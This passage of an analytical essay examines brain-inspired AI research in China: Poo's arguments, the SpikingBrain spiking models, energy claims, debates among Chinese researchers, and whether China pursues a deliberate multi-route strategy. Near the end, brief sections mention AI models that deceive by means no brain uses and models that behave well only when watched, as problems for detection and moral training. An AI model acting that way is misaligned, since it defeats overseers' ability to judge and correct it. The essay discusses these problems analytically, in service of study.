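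*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 5-billion-weight model that kept over 95% of the performance of Qwen3-4B, the model it came from. Adding spikes lowered performance by only another 0.69%. In a simulated circuit, spikes reduced power by 46 to 48% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the earlier estimate for the same comparison was 85%. The two figures are for different models and slightly different codes, but I trust the simulation more, and nearly halving the power is still a substantial gain.

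The papers' most striking numbers have little to do with spikes. SpikingBrain2.0 starts answering a 4-million-token prompt about ten times as fast as the original because it replaces most of the Transformer's attention with versions that need less computation. Pan and colleagues compare these versions to the way the hippocampus and cortex select what to remember, but other developers use similar methods without the comparison.

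### Training by backpropagation, and the case for new chips

Backpropagation also trained the SpikingBrain models, as is usual for spiking networks. It relies on calculating how a small change in a unit's input affects its output. A spiking unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change usually has no effect and gives no guidance for training. Engineers therefore calculate corrections as if the jump were a smooth slope or, as in SpikingBrain, as if the rounding had not happened. Even in 2018, when STDP was more common, *Training Deep Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks With STDP-Based Unsupervised Pre-training* used it only for the first stage of training and then used backpropagation.

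Spiking networks have not displaced ordinary ones either. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* acknowledged in 2022 that spiking networks often perform worse than ordinary ones. In 2026, the goal for SpikingBrain2.0 was still to match a small ordinary model.

Supporters can reply that the way a network learned doesn't affect how much energy it takes to run. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and keep memory next to processing, have relied almost entirely on training done elsewhere, according to *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware*. A network could learn by backpropagation on ordinary chips and then run on neuromorphic ones with little energy. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-weight language model to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and reported, as a preliminary result, that it used about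 half the energy of a Transformer on a small graphics chip.

This is a fair defence of spikes, but it means abandoning the learning rules, the part of the biology Poo knows best. It also depends on chips that few people can buy, while ordinary chips keep improving. A second version of SpikingBrain2.0 has no spikes and uses 8-bit arithmetic on existing Nvidia chips. It loses only 0.24% in accuracy and starts answering a 250,000-token prompt 2.5 times as fast as the original.

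Spikes should help most in devices that spend most of their time waiting, such as a camera watching an empty room. In a data centre, one chip usually handles many users' requests together and fetches each weight once for all of them, so it can skip a unit's weights only if that unit is silent for every user. With three users, if 18.4% of units are silent for each user independently, only 0.6% are silent for all three.

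## The essay in the Chinese debate on brain-inspired AI

When Poo argued in his late 2018 essay that AI needs brain research, China had settled the contents of its national brain programme but had not yet funded it. In a lecture the following year, he said that scientists had discussed the programme, known as the China Brain Project, for four years and that it would probably start in 2019. The science ministry issued its first large call for proposals, worth about 3.1 billion yuan, in 2021.

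### The Brain Project and the Academy's centre

In their 2016 overview, *脑科学与类脑研究概述*, Poo, Bo Xu and Tan Tieniu describe the project as a body with two wings. The body is basic research on how the brain perceives, remembers, decides and uses language. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease. The other is brain-inspired computing, which includes new network models, chips that imitate neurons, software for those chips, robots that learn as they grow, brain–computer interfaces and ways of stimulating a living brain. The programme was mainly about the brain itself, and better AI was one of several aims.

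The three conceded that the fields have completely different goals, since brain scientists want to understand the brain and engineers want to build a new generation of technology. They still thought that which country took the lead would depend largely on who first combined the two fields.

The Academy was already trying this out. Its centre opened in August 2014 for brain science alone and added AI the next year. Members stayed at their own institutes but had to put most of their effort into joint projects and spend at least two weeks a year at a partner institution. Poo ran the division on cognition, and Xu ran the one on brain-inspired devices. The 2016 staff chart names nobody under "new neural computing devices", so the work furthest from ordinary computing had no team.

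Interest extended beyond the Academy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2018) reported on a forum of the National Natural Science Foundation, a major state funder, in *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("AI: review and prospects"). They listed brain-inspired computing as one of three areas to consider for future grants, along with the foundations of AI and the use of AI in manufacturing.

### Whether to copy the brain, and how closely

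Chinese researchers could agree to fund brain-inspired AI partly because the term was so broad. Tao Jianhua and Chen Yunji (2016), both members of Poo's centre, defined it as machine intelligence inspired by the mechanisms of nerves and of human cognition and behaviour. This definition covered both machines that copy the spiking of neurons and machines that copy human thinking. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the engineer Li Deyi proposed a machine of the second kind at the 2017 Beijing seminar where Poo spoke about plasticity. It was a "driving brain" for cars, modelled on a human driver's cognition.

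Two months before Poo's essay, Zhang Xiaolin, another member of the centre, submitted an article with a similar message, *类脑智能引导AI未来* ("Brain-inspired intelligence brightens the future of AI", 2018). It acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether AI should be brain-like at all, and if so, how. Zhang had spent years building artificial vision systems, and his team planned a "cyber-brain" that would combine intelligence, perception and manipulation so that they could study how machines become autonomous. Zhang wanted to copy the whole loop from seeing to acting, whereas Poo emphasized synapses.

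Zeng Yi, of the Academy's Institute of Automation, wanted to stay closer to the biology. In 2018 he told 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*) that AI lacked generality because of how computers work. He argued that people have to describe a problem formally before a machine can work on it, so human understanding limits what the machine can do, and that a program fixed in advance cannot evolve when its environment changes. Poo, Xu and Tan had made the first of these points in almost the same words in 2016.

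The argument that a stored program can never go beyond what its programmers foresaw would also apply to Zeng's own spiking networks, which run on ordinary computers. In practice, a learning program can stay the same while the weights it produces change with the data, which is how AlphaGo found moves its programmers could not have found.

Zeng has since given another reason. He believes people can build AI that is beneficial as well as capable only by mirroring the brain's structure and the way evolution shaped it. But human brains also produce cruelty and deceit, so a faithful copy would need some further safeguard.

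Four years after Poo's essay, *National Science Review* published *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022), which reported a discussion of brain-inspired AI among seven Chinese researchers. The title was close to the position of Zhou Zhi-Hua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University. Zhou pointed out that birds inspired aircraft, but aircraft fly differently and nobody considers this a problem. He thought neuroscience could suggest what to attempt, but the method usually had to come from mathematics and engineering. He said researchers had tried to copy the neuron's spikes for half a century with very limited success.

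Zhou's example was deep learning. Until about 2005, nobody knew how to train a network of more than about five layers, because the corrections shrank as they passed back through the layers. If each layer passes on a quarter of the correction it receives, less than a millionth is left after ten layers. The breakthrough was to train one layer at a time and then adjust all the layers together, which Zhou called a computational trick.

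The history of flight supports Poo more than Zhou's analogy suggests. The Wright brothers learned how to keep a plane level by watching buzzards twist their wingtips. Copying that mechanism closely was a useful first step, even though later designers replaced twisting wings with hinged flaps.

The neuroscientists in the discussion thought AI had left out a great deal. Gu Yong, from Poo's centre, listed much the same missing circuits and cell types as Poo does. He Sheng, of the Academy's Institute of Biophysics, gave an example of what backward connections do. A person who sees a blurred triangle may take it for a knife in a kitchen and a hairdryer in a bathroom. A Transformer for images can also do this, without backward connections. It compares every part of a picture with every other part, so the rest of the kitchen can influence how it interprets the triangle.

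Gu also regards human intelligence as one of many possible kinds, which counts against copying it closely. He noted that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, found moves no person had thought of.

Tan went further than Zhou, saying that an AI with the whole of human intelligence was neither possible nor necessary and that special-purpose systems would be enough. This is surprising because he had co-authored the 2016 overview, which lists AI's lack of generality among its main failings. ChatGPT came out eight months after the discussion was published, and hundreds of millions of people evidently found it convenient to use one system for many tasks.

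### After ChatGPT

After LLMs arrived, the debate shifted from whether AI should resemble the brain to whether LLMs would be enough. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of leading Chinese researchers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the most hostile to LLMs. He compares building them to climbing Everest to reach the moon, since the climbers get higher but will never arrive. He argues, among other things, that LLMs lack causal and mathematical reasoning and have no cognitive architecture, meaning a designed arrangement of parts for goals, memory and planning. The point about mathematics is out of date. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International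 Mathematical Olympiad, and models have gone much further since.

More interestingly, Zhu demands that a general AI invent its own tasks, guided by values, instead of waiting for instructions. This gives Poo little support, because Zhu wants to copy the organisation of a mind, with little attention to spikes and synapses.

Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backs three routes at once: training models on large amounts of data, building robots that learn by trial and error, and emulating the brain. He expects LLMs to keep improving with size, but he thinks what they learn from stored data is static, while a brain keeps changing and a robot can gain new abilities from its surroundings. His Peking University laboratory works on spiking networks and on a "spike camera". The camera captures 40,000 frames a second and is useful whether or not spiking networks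 ever match LLMs. Each pixel collects light until it reaches a threshold and then fires, much like the model neuron described earlier.

Tang Jie, of Tsinghua University, founded the LLM company Zhipu. He believes that models can still improve a lot by getting larger, but that this won't guarantee general AI. He thinks they also need to act in the physical world. In his view, machine intelligence need not work like the brain, but studying the brain may suggest how to build it. Hassabis and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. This view has held up best so far, since LLMs have kept improving and the useful ideas from brain research have mostly been general.

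### How Poo's case changed

In 2016 Poo and his co-authors complained that AI needed a separate system for each task. In 2019 he said that deep networks were still far behind the brain, citing the chatbot Xiaoice, which people could easily tell was a machine. He also proposed a harder version of the Turing test. A robot and a person would each use a mechanical hand to play with a toy while talking about what they were doing, and judges would try to tell which was the robot. In another version, judges would watch a team at play and try to pick out the robot. He thought a brain-inspired AI might pass in 20 or 30 years.

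Four years later, in *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, Xu and Poo wrote that LLMs had largely passed the classical Turing test. They called the models a feasible approach to general AI, with no known upper limit, and expected them to become more capable when combined with robots. Like most people working on AI, Poo had evidently not foreseen this in 2019. The claim about the Turing test was slightly early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version in which judges talked to a person and a model at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time.

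Having granted all this, Xu and Poo needed a different reason to study the brain, and they chose energy use. They worried more about the energy used in running LLMs than in training them, because a company trains a model once but people use it constantly. They put the training cost of ChatGPT at about $1.7 million and the cost of using it at 0.177 cents per 1,000 tokens. At those prices, 960 million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost as much as the training. People make that many Google searches in about two hours. By an estimate they cite, using ChatGPT for every Google search would take more than 4 million of Nvidia's A100 chips.

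Their reasoning about total use is right, and a single answer could still take less energy than a person would need to write it. However, Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5 had fallen about 280-fold in two years. Prices don't measure energy directly, but this fall shows how much ordinary engineering could save without help from neuroscience.

Xu and Poo still found LLMs lacking, mostly in structure, because the models grow by adding more of the same units and connections. They suggested that engineers use the new maps of the brain's cell types and their connections. But Poo, Xu and Tan had estimated in 2016 that a complete map at the level of single cells would take at least 10 to 15 years for a mouse and perhaps more than 20 to 30 for a monkey. He Sheng warned in the 2022 discussion that even with a full map of a zebrafish's brain, no one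 could yet tell what the fish remembers.

On learning, Xu and Poo recommended combining the usual method of adjusting connections step by step to reduce error with STDP and other rules taken from synapses, including one in which chemicals like dopamine alter how easily a synapse changes. They also mentioned a hypothesis called NGRAD, in which a neuron represents its error as a difference in its own activity. For example, if a neuron fires 10 times a second by itself and 12 times with feedback from later areas, the difference of 2 causes its synapses to strengthen, so the neuron needs no separate channel for errors. This would keep the core of backpropagation while removing the features that seem impossible in a brain.

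Xu and Poo ended their article by warning that a few profit-driven corporations, and individuals with uncertain motives, could control the most powerful AI. They compared this to unregulated nuclear power or biotechnology, and called for governments and industries to agree on global rules for the sake of humanity's survival. They presented governments only as part of the solution, although a state can concentrate power at least as well as a company can. Their call for global rules is also in tension with the first half of the article. If brain-inspired methods made powerful AI cheap to train and run, fewer people would depend on large corporations for it, but regulators would have far more developers to watch.

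### Detecting human-like behaviour and teaching morals

By 2025 Poo was describing AI as approaching human-level intelligence, and he saw two further uses for brain science. In a lecture that year, he said that neuroscience-based methods would be essential for detecting human-like behaviour in AI and keeping it ethical, and that child development could guide the education of safe and moral AI.

The obvious methods for detection are the ones used on animals. Neuroscientists record the activity that accompanies a behaviour, then alter that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Both steps are easier in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit and replay the same moment as often as they like. AI researchers already do a lot of this work, which they call interpretability, but it is hard to know what they have found. To identify the internal signs of lying, for example,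 they need cases in which a model has certainly lied, and then have to check that the same signs appear in other kinds of lies.

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscientists' methods on a simulated 1970s computer chip running three video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that only *Donkey Kong* needed to run. A neuroscientist might have called these the *Donkey Kong* transistors, but they actually performed simple arithmetic or logic that the other games did not need. The methods revealed real patterns but not how the chip worked, even though engineers fully understood its design.

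Chen and colleagues have proposed a framework for a different approach, which is to measure how closely a network resembles a brain. This measure could mislead in two ways. A network might respond to pictures much as a brain does without otherwise behaving like a person. The measure might also miss a network that deceives people by means no brain uses, which is the more important error when trying to detect bad behaviour.

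Moral education would require a machine to have some counterpart to what a child brings to the lessons. Young children want approval, get upset when others cry and depend on the people who teach them. An LLM starts training with none of this, so its developers would have to build in a substitute and show that it has the same effect. They would also have to distinguish a model that has acquired good values from one that has learned to behave well only when it is being watched. And a model's weights normally stay fixed after release, whereas a child's lessons build on one another for years.

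The amount of training text is a further obstacle. In the 2022 discussion, Gu worried that chatbots pick up racist and violent language from this text, and Zhou replied that there would never be enough people to screen it all. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person can read 120,000 words daily. One person could therefore check the 100 million words a child hears by the age of 13 in a little over two years, but would need about 250,000 years to check the roughly 11 trillion words used to train Llama 3.1.

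Developers can filter text automatically, and after the first stage of training they already train models further to behave well. But having people choose every experience a machine learns from is practical only if the machine needs about as little data as a child does. This may be the best reason to care about how little data the brain needs, and it would still hold if chips became cheaper.

Poo also does not say whose morals the machine should learn. Zhu's institute, which unveiled a virtual child called Tong Tong in 2024, includes values in its test for general AI. Hannas and colleagues think Zhu's approach would suit the Communist Party, because an AI with built-in socialist values would be easier to control than an LLM.

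### Whether China is following a deliberate plan

Hannas and colleagues argue that China is deliberately pursuing several routes to general AI while American companies invest almost entirely in LLMs. They warn that China could gain a lead if LLMs stall, and recommend that the US government fund alternatives and watch Chinese research more closely.

They rely on official plans as well as the researchers' statements. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired intelligence and robots. In March 2024 a vice president of the Academy called for exploring general AI in multiple ways. The next month Haidian, the district where many of Beijing's AI companies are based, published a three-year plan for AI with a body.

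They also searched for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and LLMs, and found 78. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and a subject expert picked 24 of the rest as examples of work on the problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

These papers are weak evidence for a strategy. Any country that does much AI research will produce some work on the faults of LLMs, and Hannas and colleagues did not run the same search on American papers. Many of the 24 papers are about making LLMs work better, for instance by adapting them to new subjects more efficiently. Judging by the titles, only three concern brain-inspired networks, and one of those is the 2023 work on catastrophic forgetting by Poo's group.

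The official plans have a similar problem. In the relevant part of Beijing's plan, four of the five items concern LLMs, and the new paths share the last one. Governments like to mention every promising technology, and they can do so without committing to any of them.

Scientists also make public statements partly to win support. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that LLMs are a dead end, so it would be hard for him to say otherwise. Hannas and colleagues also count Xu and Poo among the sceptics. They quote Xu and Poo's criticism of backpropagation but leave out their view that LLMs offer a feasible approach to general AI.

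The comparison with solar panels, where Chinese state investment led to a dominant share of the world market, is not convincing either. Solar panels already worked when China began to invest, and the task was to make them cheaply. Nobody has yet built a general AI by any of the alternative routes.

Where money and computing power go is a better test of strategy. In January 2025, the month CSET published its report, DeepSeek released R1, an LLM trained to reason at length, which became China's best-known AI system. The next month Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about 120 times the funding in the Brain Project's first call, most of which was not for AI. Tang's Zhipu raised over 4 billion Hong Kong dollars when it went public in January 2026. Comparing corporate investment with research grants exaggerates the gap, because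 data centres cost more than laboratories, but LLMs clearly have more money and computing power behind them than brain-inspired AI does.

The alternatives do get support. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a computer with 960 neuromorphic chips and more than 2 billion artificial spiking neurons. It draws about 2,000 watts, which is little power for a large computer but roughly 4,000 times as much per neuron as a human brain uses. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan named brain–computer interfaces and embodied AI among the industries to develop. Both are close to what Huang and Zhu want and can be developed without an AI that works like a brain.

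Hannas and colleagues are therefore right that China supports several routes, but most of the spending appears to go to one of them. The others also depend on that one. Xu's institute, for example, built SpikingBrain and its successor by converting Alibaba's Qwen models.
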